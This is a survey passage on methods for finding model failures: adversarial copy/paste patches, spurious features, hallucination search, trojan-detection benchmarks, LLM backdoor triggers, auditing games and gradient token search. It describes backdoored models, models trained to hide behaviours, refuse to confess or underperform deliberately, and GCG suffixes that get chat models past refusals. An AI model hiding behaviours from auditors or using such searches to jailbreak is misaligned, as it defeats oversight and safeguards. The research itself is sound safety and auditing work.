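The copy/paste test checks that hypothesis. A person looks at several patches for the same pair of classes, names what they have in common, finds a natural picture of it and pastes the picture into photographs of the original class. The natural picture wasn't optimised against the network, so if the network still makes the predicted mistake, the description identifies a real weakness in the network.

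The patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly, so Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

Those figures are the network's confidence on a single picture, not an error rate. For each pair of classes, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches on 50 photographs and published the six photographs where confidence in the target class rose most. The network's confidence that the picture showed a bee also started at only 55%, and the traffic light may have covered something that helped to identify the bee. Pasting other objects in the same place would show how much the traffic light itself matters.

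They also found that a blue object could make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one. Feature visualisations of the two target classes showed little sign of traffic lights for "fly" and no extra blue for "African elephant", so the associations may depend on the original object being in the picture. An attack can find such combinations because it starts from photographs of the original class, whereas a visualisation of the target class alone is likely to miss them.

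### SNAFUE and the automated search

In the bee example, people had to interpret the patches and choose what to paste. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), which automates both steps.

SNAFUE first generates ten patches for a pair of classes. It then compares the network's representations of these patches with its representations of about 250,000 natural images and picks the 300 closest matches, excluding any that the network classifies as possibly showing the target class. Finally, it pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target class.

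The method automatically reproduced all nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of. They left out one example from the 2021 study, an attempt to get traffic lights classified as flies, because the pasted images had not caused that error.

A broader search paired each of ImageNet's thousand classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. A patch's success rate was the share of photographs the network classified as the target class with the patch, minus the share without it.

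| Patches | Number tested | Success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images, similar classes | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Pieces of target-class photographs, similar classes (control) | not given | 10.4% |
| Natural images, clothing to traffic objects | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The control used pieces of real target objects, and pasting a piece of a real printer onto a photocopier could reasonably make it look like a printer. SNAFUE's 6.9% success rate was about two thirds of the control's. But the paired classes were easy to confuse anyway, so part of the effect may come from covering up the original object. Randomly chosen patches would be a useful second control.

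Attacks between unrelated classes matter more for safety, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian's clothing for a traffic sign is dangerous. In this test, only one natural patch in 1,000 fooled the network on at least half the photographs, although 54% fooled it at least once. The generated patches usually succeeded more than half the time, so the closest natural images lacked most of what made the generated patches work.

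Many of the failures are easy to describe. Adding a cat to an image made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and adding a young child made it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle, probably because cats often appear with cartons and young children with tricycles in the training photographs. Other failures, such as mistaking black-and-white birds for killer whales, look more like quirks of the network's representation. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) includes SNAFUE in a comparison of tools for finding planted trojans.

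### Using a robust network to explain another network's errors

Another approach starts with errors a network already makes and uses a robust network to describe what the misclassified photographs have in common. Barlow, the version Singla, Nushi and colleagues present in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), relies on Engstrom and colleagues' finding that the numbers in a robust network's representation often correspond to things people recognise.

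Barlow records those numbers for every photograph in a class and marks whether the network under study classified it correctly. It then fits a small decision tree to find a number that separates errors from correct answers. To show a person what that number represents, Barlow displays the photographs where it is highest, heat maps of where it responds, and versions of the photographs changed by gradient steps to increase it.

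For a standard ResNet-50, one such number responded to buckles on purses. The network misclassified 30.9% of purse photographs overall and 41.8% of those where the number was low. The low group contained 64% of the errors. These figures imply that it contained about 47% of the photographs and that the error rate in the rest was about 21%. In another case, when the network answered "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a dog breed, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% when no collar was visible.

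The researchers collected 5,971 answers from 312 online workers about 1,200 visualisations. On average, workers found more than 800 of them easy to understand and described them confidently. In a separate study, all 14 Microsoft practitioners could describe the images in at least one of the two groups they inspected, and ten could describe both. One practitioner noticed that a feature used for seat belts looked like "a hair detector".

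But these results are correlations. Purses without a visible buckle might be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual angle or poor lighting, so adding a buckle might not help. Barlow also can't find an association that leads to *correct* answers. If nearly every photograph of a duck shows water, a network can rely on water and make hardly any errors on the test set.

### Finding associations behind correct answers

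Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for spurious features, which show something that often accompanies an object but isn't part of it. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five features of a robust ResNet-50 that contributed most to the class's score, whether or not the model's answers were right. Five online workers judged whether each of the 1,160 features showed part of the object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 features in 93 classes were spurious.

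The workers judged each feature from only five photographs. Singla and Feizi extended each judgement to the 65 photographs in each class that showed the feature most strongly. In a second survey, workers confirmed that the heat maps for the strongest and weakest of those photographs showed the same thing for 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%).

They then used the heat maps to add noise to selected parts of the photographs. Without noise, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when they added noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when they added it to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head. The regions differ in size, so they received different total amounts of noise, but the pattern was similar when the researchers matched the amounts.

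This shows that the network is sensitive to the background, but not that water alone would make it predict "drake". In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) apply a stricter test. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger the class when the object is absent, and they check this with real photographs.

To find candidates, they multiply each number in a robust ResNet-50's representation by its weight for class k. Principal component analysis of the results for that class's training images finds the main ways in which those images differ. The class score becomes a sum of contributions from these components, plus a constant:

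f(x)ₖ = Σ αₗ(x) + constant.

For each of the 128 largest components, PGD starts from a grey image and increases αₗ within an L2 budget of 30. If the resulting image mostly shows a bird feeder and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably a harmful feature. This step requires a robust network.

A machine learning researcher inspected the ten most confidently classified pictures for each class, along with training photographs and heat maps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and produced 337 candidate spurious features. A second person removed those they disagreed with, leaving 322 across 233 classes. These features included graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus leaves for "koala" and water jets for "fireboat".

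The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 real photographs for each of 100 of these features, all showing the feature without the object. Two people had to agree on every photograph. A model's score on the dataset is the AUC, the probability that it gives a higher class probability to a genuine photograph of the class than to one showing only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | AUC | AUC after a repair (SpuFix) |
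|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, larger dataset first | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B, larger dataset first | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G, several large datasets first | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The associations carried over from the robust network to standard ones, which suggests that they come largely from the training photographs. The larger dataset helped, probably in part because it has separate classes for things like bird feeders. But the scores exaggerate how badly some models do compared with others, because every photograph had to fool at least two of four classifiers. One of the four was the robust ResNet-50, whose features also helped to select the photographs.

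### Searching with diffusion models and text

A diffusion model can take the place of the robust network, since it restricts the search to images that look natural. In DiG-IN, Augustin and colleagues adjust the model's starting noise and its internal encoding of the text prompt while leaving its weights alone. To find where two classifiers disagree, they maximise

p₁(class | image) − p₂(class | image).

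One study compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP. Some of CLIP's errors apparently came from matching images to class names. It classified a waffle as "waffle iron", a stone arch bridge as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". A search of a large web collection found similar real photographs that CLIP misclassified in the same way. CLIP also made the bridge error on 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts.

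This method doesn't require anyone to list possible causes in advance. Augustin and colleagues contrast it with pasted patches, which don't blend into the picture, and with fixed templates, which cover only what their writers thought of. But the method can't find a failure that occurs only on images the diffusion model can't generate.

The same team applied the idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for object hallucinations, where a model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see an object that isn't there. For each of 380 objects, their program

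1. has a language model write 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it
2. in one version, turns each description into an image and optimises it to mislead the model
3. uses the descriptions or images to retrieve 1,000 real pictures from ReLAION-5B, a collection of web images, and keeps those that fool the model
4. retrieves 50 similar pictures for each of these, tests them too, and groups the ones that fool the model into clusters.

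The optimisation in step 2 minimises

−log p("Yes" | image, question) − log( 1 − p(object | image) ),

where the second probability comes from a separate object detector. Without that term, the easiest solution would be to draw the object. The detector also checks the real pictures, with a low threshold so that even a weak sign of the object rules a picture out.

| Model searched | Pictures found: text | Pictures found: optimised | Clusters: text | Clusters: optimised |
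|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 162,400 | 252,000 | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 78,500 | 133,800 | 2,001 | 3,229 |

The text version mostly found plausible associations, such as fireboats for "water cannon". The optimised version also found stranger ones, such as beads for "leopard" and cartoon frogs for "dam". Augustin and colleagues checked ten pictures per object from the optimised search on PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% and 7.8% were ambiguous, so about one in eight was not a clear hallucination. That share was much higher among PaliGemma's apparent errors on POPE, an established benchmark, where 25.5% of 137 pictures contained the object and 22.6% were ambiguous.

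The pictures also fooled some other models, though the rate varied from 60% on average for one model to 18% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 11% for Llama 3.2. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

*SpurLens* (2025) ranked the visual cues that most affect a model's answers. For LLaVA and the object "bird", the strongest cue was "feeder", similar to the association between hummingbirds and feeders in ImageNet classifiers. Across the models tested, hallucinations were at least 5 times as common in COCO pictures with strong cues, and at least 18 times as common in ImageNet pictures with strong cues.

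*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent for this search. The agent proposes an attribute that a classifier might rely on and runs experiments until it reaches a conclusion. It then tests that conclusion on new images with and without the attribute, and starts again if the classifier doesn't behave as predicted. This is similar to the copy/paste test, except that an agent names the pattern instead of a person.

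*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions that a vision-language model gets wrong. The agent found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and its questions became more complex during training. Another vision-language model judged the answers, so errors both models share could go unnoticed.

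Some new methods still include human checks. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can locate an object after changes to the image, the text or both, then gives people the same task with the same altered inputs. If people also fail, the changes may have made the task impossible.

### How common the failures are

A search can find a failure without showing that it matters in practice. The number of errors an association causes depends on how often the cue appears and how often the model fails when it does. About half of the purse photographs had no visible buckle, so even a moderate increase in the error rate affected many photographs. Images of a traffic light on a bee are rare, so they would cause few errors even if the network misclassified every one.

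On POPE, PaliGemma 2 correctly answered "no" for 97.3% of the pictures labelled as not containing the object it was asked about. On a test built from pictures that DASH had found, it did so for only 40.9%. Those pictures were chosen because they had fooled other models, so the lower figure can't be used to estimate how often users would see hallucinations. POPE is also limited, because it covers only 80 common objects.

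Rare failures can still matter when a model is used on billions of images, because some of those images will contain unusual combinations. An ordinary test set won't reveal these failures. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that if nearly every bird feeder in the test set has a hummingbird beside it, a model that associates feeders with hummingbirds doesn't lose accuracy on the test. Estimating the risk would require random samples from the setting where people use the model, but the samples in these studies came mostly from failures that had already been found.

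The number of spurious features found also depends on the criteria for reporting them. An extension of Singla and Feizi's method to all of ImageNet found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, about twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found with stricter criteria. But it missed the hummingbird feeder, because it examined each number in the representation separately, and the most important ones for the hummingbird class all corresponded to similar things in the images. So neither count is a good estimate of how many such associations a network has. Singla and Feizi add that their method may miss signals that can't be isolated to one part of an image, such as gender or race.

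### Repairing an association

Once researchers know which component represents a spurious feature, they can stop it from raising the class score. Neuhaus and colleagues' repair, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the components that people marked as spurious:

repaired score = f(x)ₖ − Σ max( αₗ(x), 0 ).

The method needs no retraining, and the researchers transferred it to other networks by finding the direction in each network's representation that varies most closely with the original component. It helped the robust ResNet-50 considerably, but most standard networks in the table gained 0.01 or less. The robust network's clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points, partly because some test photographs of classes such as "puck" don't visibly contain the object after cropping, so the network could only get the expected answer from the spurious feature.

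Fine-tuning on the failures gives a similarly mixed result. Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma to answer "no" for pictures that DASH had found and "yes" for pictures that did contain the objects. Its accuracy on their benchmark rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, and scores for captions and general questions also fell slightly. The benchmark pictures were not used in training, but DASH had found both sets with the same method and list of objects, so a gain of 2.2 points on AMBER, a separate benchmark, is better evidence that the training helped more generally.

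A repair could also make a model rely more on another cue. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, cites a study in which reducing a model's use of one shortcut increased its use of others. If a hummingbird classifier can no longer use the feeder, it might rely on red flowers instead. Testing the repaired model on more pictures of feeders wouldn't reveal this, but running the whole search again might.

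## Tests with planted flaws: whether the tools find what is there

When a search finds that adding a cat to a photograph makes a network mistake an envelope for a carton, researchers can check the result on more photographs. But nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's flaws, so researchers can't count the flaws the search missed or tell which of two tools misses more.

Researchers can test these tools by planting flaws in a model. One such flaw is a trojan, a hidden behaviour trained into the model and set off by a chosen trigger. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can check whether a tool helps people find it. *What Do You See?* (2020) used 36 trojaned image classifiers to compare seven explanation methods. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* used triggers that people can recognise, such as a fork, and tested whether people could identify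 them.

### Twelve trojans in one image classifier

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes through ImageNet, with a small share of the images altered or relabelled so that the network learned twelve trojans. Its clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

| Type (four of each) | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
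| Style | The whole photograph repainted in a texture | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans worked only on one class of image. A strawberry made the network label a red wolf as a "goose" but was meant to have no effect on other animals. The natural-feature trojans are the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way.

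The first test covered 16 methods for making saliency maps. Each method got images that contained a trigger patch, and the researchers measured how well its map matched the patch's true position. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The test was easier than a real audit, because an auditor wouldn't have images containing the trigger.

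The second test covered nine tools that need no such images. Eight of them generate pictures, and SNAFUE retrieves natural ones. For each trojan, each tool produced 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best. People then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A hundred people saw each tool's pictures, and another hundred saw the pictures from all nine tools together. The table averages the published results for the four trojans of each type.

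| Tool | Patch | Natural feature | Style | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level attack from 2021 | 51% | 80% | 12% | 47% |
| Feature-level attack with a retrained generator | 42% | 71% | 13% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 77% | 10% | 39% |
| Best version of feature visualisation | 62% | 45% | 6% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 25% | 18% | 30% |
| TABOR, a trojan detector | 20% | 9% | 27% | 18% |
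| All nine tools together | 58% | 81% | 8% | 49% |

The three best tools were the feature-level attack and two variants of it. But a tool's origin in attack research didn't guarantee good results. Adversarial patches and TABOR also use gradients to find an input that produces the target class, and they did much worse. They adjust pixels directly, while the three best tools use a generator or real photographs, which makes people more likely to recognise what is in their images. Feature visualisation did best on patches.

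No tool did well on the style trojans overall. TABOR's 27% is above chance, but its pictures looked like noise, and the researchers suspect the noise happened to resemble some of the right answers more than the wrong ones. Missing candidates explain only part of SNAFUE's low score on patches. Even when the researchers added the four trigger patches to its collection of pictures, it ranked the right one in its top ten for only two of the four trojans.

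### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on two challenges that used the same network. In the first, entrants had to help people identify the twelve known trojans more than 49% of the time. In the second, they had to find the triggers of four secret natural-feature trojans, using any method.

| Entry | Method | Secret triggers found |
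|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains a generator to make patches that fool the network | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Measures the network's sensitivity to a long list of words | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Reconstructs a trigger, captions it and redraws it with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Feature visualisation with very weak image priors | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Retrieves natural pictures | 1 of 4 |

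RFLA-Gen2, an updated feature-level attack, also set a new record in the first challenge. The official results on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page list FEUD second and TextCAVs third, although TextCAVs had found more of the secret triggers, which is a different task from showing them to someone else. Style trojans remained hard to find.

Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for instance, looked for words that affected the trojaned network but not an ordinary ImageNet network. An auditor can do this only with a comparable model known to be clean.

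The benchmark scores answers only against the planted flaws, so it counts a natural flaw as a mistake. This may have happened with SNAFUE. For the trojan that produced "punching bag", it guessed boxing gloves, but the planted trigger was a potted plant. For the one that produced "drum", it guessed a barrel, but the trigger was a carrot. The network may well have learned to associate boxing gloves with punching bags from ordinary photographs.

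### Planted triggers in language models

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a trojan in a language model. The model names the right capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the capital is Quito.

*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that gradient-based searches for planted triggers work well on images but are much harder on text, partly because the number of possible phrases grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 3 × 10²³ five-piece phrases.

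A 2023 competition tested whether search could still find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants got all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The competition scored how reliably their phrases produced the target texts and, separately, how closely the phrases matched the planted triggers.

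*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GCG, a gradient-guided token search, nearly always found a phrase that produced the target text, scoring 0.987 on that measure. But it scored only 0.167 for matching the planted triggers, barely above the 0.14 for random guesses.

*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes a search that finds working triggers in code models even though nobody planted any. These accidental triggers are a real weakness, but they don't help an auditor find out whether someone tampered with the model.

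Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner searches for the trigger phrase indirectly, by trying to get the model to repeat memorised training examples and then looking for phrases that recur in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and flagged none of 13 clean models. It depends on the model having memorised those examples, but in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in their own backdoored model.

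Their own method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It trains a clean model to copy the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then ranks other prompts by how much the two models still differ on them. In tests on eight planted backdoors, the method ranked 518 groups of prompts, and its top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02 or less. However, Haselhorst and colleagues had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. The result shows that the method can rank a relevant topic highly when the topic is on the list.

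### Auditing models for hidden behaviours

Many worrying behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, don't depend on a secret phrase. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have such a behaviour and others try to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two games from 2025. In one, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In the other, black-box access, which lets auditors use a model but not inspect its internals, wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

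People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, in one of two ways. The agent questioned a model, made ten guesses about its behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It did this 16 times with each set of tools on each model.

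| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's side, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer), with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
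| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all search over inputs, using prompts written by a language model rather than tokens chosen with gradients. The study didn't test gradient-guided token search, which descends directly from adversarial attacks, so its results don't show how that method would have compared.

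The agent used the techniques poorly when left alone. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools that read the model's internals helped with some models. In one version, the agent found one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Prefilling with the second model revealed it in 15.

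The averages hide large differences between models. Text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It may have done well there partly because continuing a document resembles how those models were trained. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

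In an earlier study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. Input-based methods worked best here too, namely prefilling and making the model write the user's side of the conversation. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into likely next words, helped less.

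### How planting changes the result

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* acknowledges that trojan training tends to create a strong link between trigger and response. Training a language model on a narrow set of examples can also leave obvious traces in its activations.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects whether tools find a planted flaw. They used seven methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that a given quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. The tools' success still varied widely. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed them into one of the model's original training stages, which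 is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. Quirks learned from another model's answers were generally much harder to detect.

Planting can also make a flaw artificially hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models that showed the same quirk 71% of the time. The logit lens detected the quirk more often in the model that still chatted normally than in the one that had started repeating itself. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool's score therefore depends partly on how much the planting damaged the model.

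In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers collected many such cases and asked a second AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a tool that describes activations in words didn't improve its predictions, though all three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games.

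This is a reason not to assume that success on planted flaws carries over to natural ones. But the tasks also differ. In an auditing game, the agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, while here it could read the conversation and only had to judge what caused the behaviour. The tools might still help find natural behaviours that nobody has noticed.

### What the searcher already knows

Most of these tests give the searcher information that a real auditor wouldn't have. People in the 2023 study chose from eight possible triggers, and entrants in the language-model competition had the exact target texts. Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. When the secret was the user's gender, that left two possible answers. Even when guesses are open-ended, the auditor knows there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues allowed ten guesses, so the agent could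 make nine false accusations without penalty.

Researchers can also tune tools to a benchmark. Entrants in the image competition knew the first twelve triggers while developing their methods, so the four secret ones are better evidence. But those four were in the same network and all of one type. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools, but their overall results include behaviours from that set. A stricter test would use new behaviours planted by people who hadn't seen the tools, and would include clean models to measure false alarms.

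## Attack algorithms reused to study and audit language models

Gradient-guided token search is the closest equivalent to projected gradient descent (PGD) for language models. Researchers first used it to attack text classifiers, but it can also help them find out which facts a model has stored or what one of its neurons responds to. AuditBench didn't test this method.

### Replacing tokens instead of nudging pixels

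A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called an embedding. PGD can raise a pixel from 128 to 129, but a similarly small change to the embedding of "cat" produces numbers that match no token. Researchers can still optimise the embeddings and round each one to the nearest token, but Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) note in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that rounding can lose much of the optimisation's effect.

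Token search only ever considers real tokens. In general terms, it

1. computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding at one position in the text
2. uses the gradient to estimate how the objective would change with each other token in that position
3. runs the model on the most promising replacements to measure the objective exactly
4. keeps the best one and repeats the process, often at another position.

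For replacing token a with token b, the estimate in step 2 is

(e_b − e_a) · ∇L,

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient. One gradient calculation ranks the whole vocabulary, whereas trying every token could take tens of thousands of runs. Like the fast gradient sign method, the estimate treats the model as linear, here between the two embeddings. But replacing a whole token is a large jump, so the ranking is rough and step 3 has to check it.

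The estimate comes from HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues used a similar search to find universal triggers, short pieces of text that have the same effect on many different inputs. AutoPrompt turned the method into a research tool in 2020. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used it in GCG to find suffixes that make a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse. Thompson and colleagues point out that attacks and studies of a model's internals can share the same search. The main difference is whether the search targets the model's output or something inside it.

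### Prompts that recall facts

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) investigated what BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, had learned before training for a particular task. These models fill in blanks, so a researcher can test for a fact by giving the model a sentence with the answer missing. The result depends heavily on the wording, and a poorly worded sentence can make the model fail on a fact it has learned.

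For each kind of fact, such as people's birthplaces, AutoPrompt therefore searches for a few prompt tokens that maximise the probability of the correct answers across up to 1,000 training examples. Shin and colleagues then tested the same tokens on other facts of the same kind.

| Model and task | Handwritten prompt | Searched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, judging film reviews | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| RoBERTa, judging film reviews | 85.2% | 91.4% |
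| BERT, recalling facts | 31.1% | 43.3% |
| BERT, finding a fact in a given sentence | 69.1% | 90.7% |
| BERT, the same task with false facts in the sentence | 28.0% | 56.4% |

The best earlier single prompt for recalling facts scored 34.1%. In the last two rows, BERT's accuracy at finding facts in a sentence fell by over 34 points when the sentence contradicted what it had learned, which shows that much of its apparent success came from memory.

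Shin and colleagues describe such scores as a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains. For capital cities, BERT got 73.9% right with the handwritten prompt and only 40.2% with the searched one, so the search had missed some of the knowledge BERT contained.

A high score also needs careful interpretation, because the search uses labelled examples. A prompt of five or seven tokens can't store hundreds of facts, but it can push the model towards common answers. Shin and colleagues banned proper nouns and the training answers from the prompts, but found that when the training data was unbalanced, the prompts often just made the most common label more likely.

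The prompts are hard to read. One used to elicit the position an athlete plays contained several sports terms but was not grammatical. It worked better than a normal sentence, but the reason isn't clear from its wording.

### Auditing as a search problem

AutoPrompt needs to know the right answers in advance. An auditor often knows only what kind of output would be bad. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore search for the prompt x and the output o together:

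maximise over x and o: φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x).

The auditing objective φ scores how well the prompt and output o match the behaviour of interest, for example a French prompt with an English continuation. The second term favours outputs that are probable continuations of the prompt. The search succeeds if the model produces exactly o when it picks its most likely token at every step.

The gradient of log p(o | x) is zero for the last output token, because this gradient only reflects how a token affects later ones. ARCA, the method of Jones and colleagues, therefore calculates exactly how likely each candidate token is to follow the text before it, and uses gradients only to estimate the candidate's effect on later tokens. It also averages the gradient over several randomly chosen tokens, which makes the ranking of candidates more reliable.

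Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which were already small by 2023 standards. In searches for a prompt that made GPT-2 name a particular US senator, ARCA succeeded in 72% of attempts and AutoPrompt's search in 58%. Some of the prompts revealed errors by GPT-2, such as naming a Texan as a senator for Oklahoma, or out-of-date facts. In searches for a harmless prompt with a toxic continuation, where the continuation wasn't specified in advance, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt's search found none.

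φ originally used a neural network to detect toxic text. The search found non-toxic text that the detector classified as toxic, so Jones and colleagues switched to a simpler score that adds up values for individual words. An optimiser that can find adversarial examples for the audited model can also find them for a model used to score its outputs.

Many of the prompts were gibberish. Jones and colleagues made them more natural by rewarding text to which the audited model assigned high probability and by setting the first few words in advance. Prompts found for the larger GPT-J were more natural even without these changes.

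### Text that activates a chosen feature

Feature visualisation has a counterpart in text. Thompson and colleagues call it dreaming. They search for a text t that maximises

f(t) − λ · (average surprise of each token, given the ones before it),

where f(t) is the activation of a neuron or a direction inside the model. The second term favours fluent text. No single λ suits every neuron, so the program keeps several candidate texts, each with a different λ, and returns a range from fluent texts with modest activations to gibberish with very high ones.

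One neuron in the model Pythia-12B responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It responded more strongly when a text combined several of these, which suggests that it adds up evidence from separate checks. A person could learn the basic pattern by reading ordinary text that activates the neuron, but would be unlikely to find the odd combinations.

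The highest activations can also mislead. Many texts unrelated to examples activated the same neuron at levels below about 5, so the dreams showed only what activated it most strongly. Thompson and colleagues also compared dreaming with a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text on random directions inside the model. Dreaming reached higher activations when any text was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when the dreams had to be reasonably fluent.

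*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the approach on a larger scale, with 486 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. It compared its own method, which combines a gradient-free start with gradient-guided replacements, against GCG, Thompson and colleagues' method and a method that uses no gradients. Its method reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the features. GCG beat the gradient-free method on only 56% of them and did worse than it in the last layers.

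GCG uses the gradient to rank and shortlist possible replacements. The shortlisted replacements that improved the text came almost evenly from the top and bottom of the ranking, although the top ranks accounted for more of the total improvement. The gradient is therefore only a rough predictor of which replacements will help. It occasionally finds an excellent one, but much of the search's success comes from trying many candidates.

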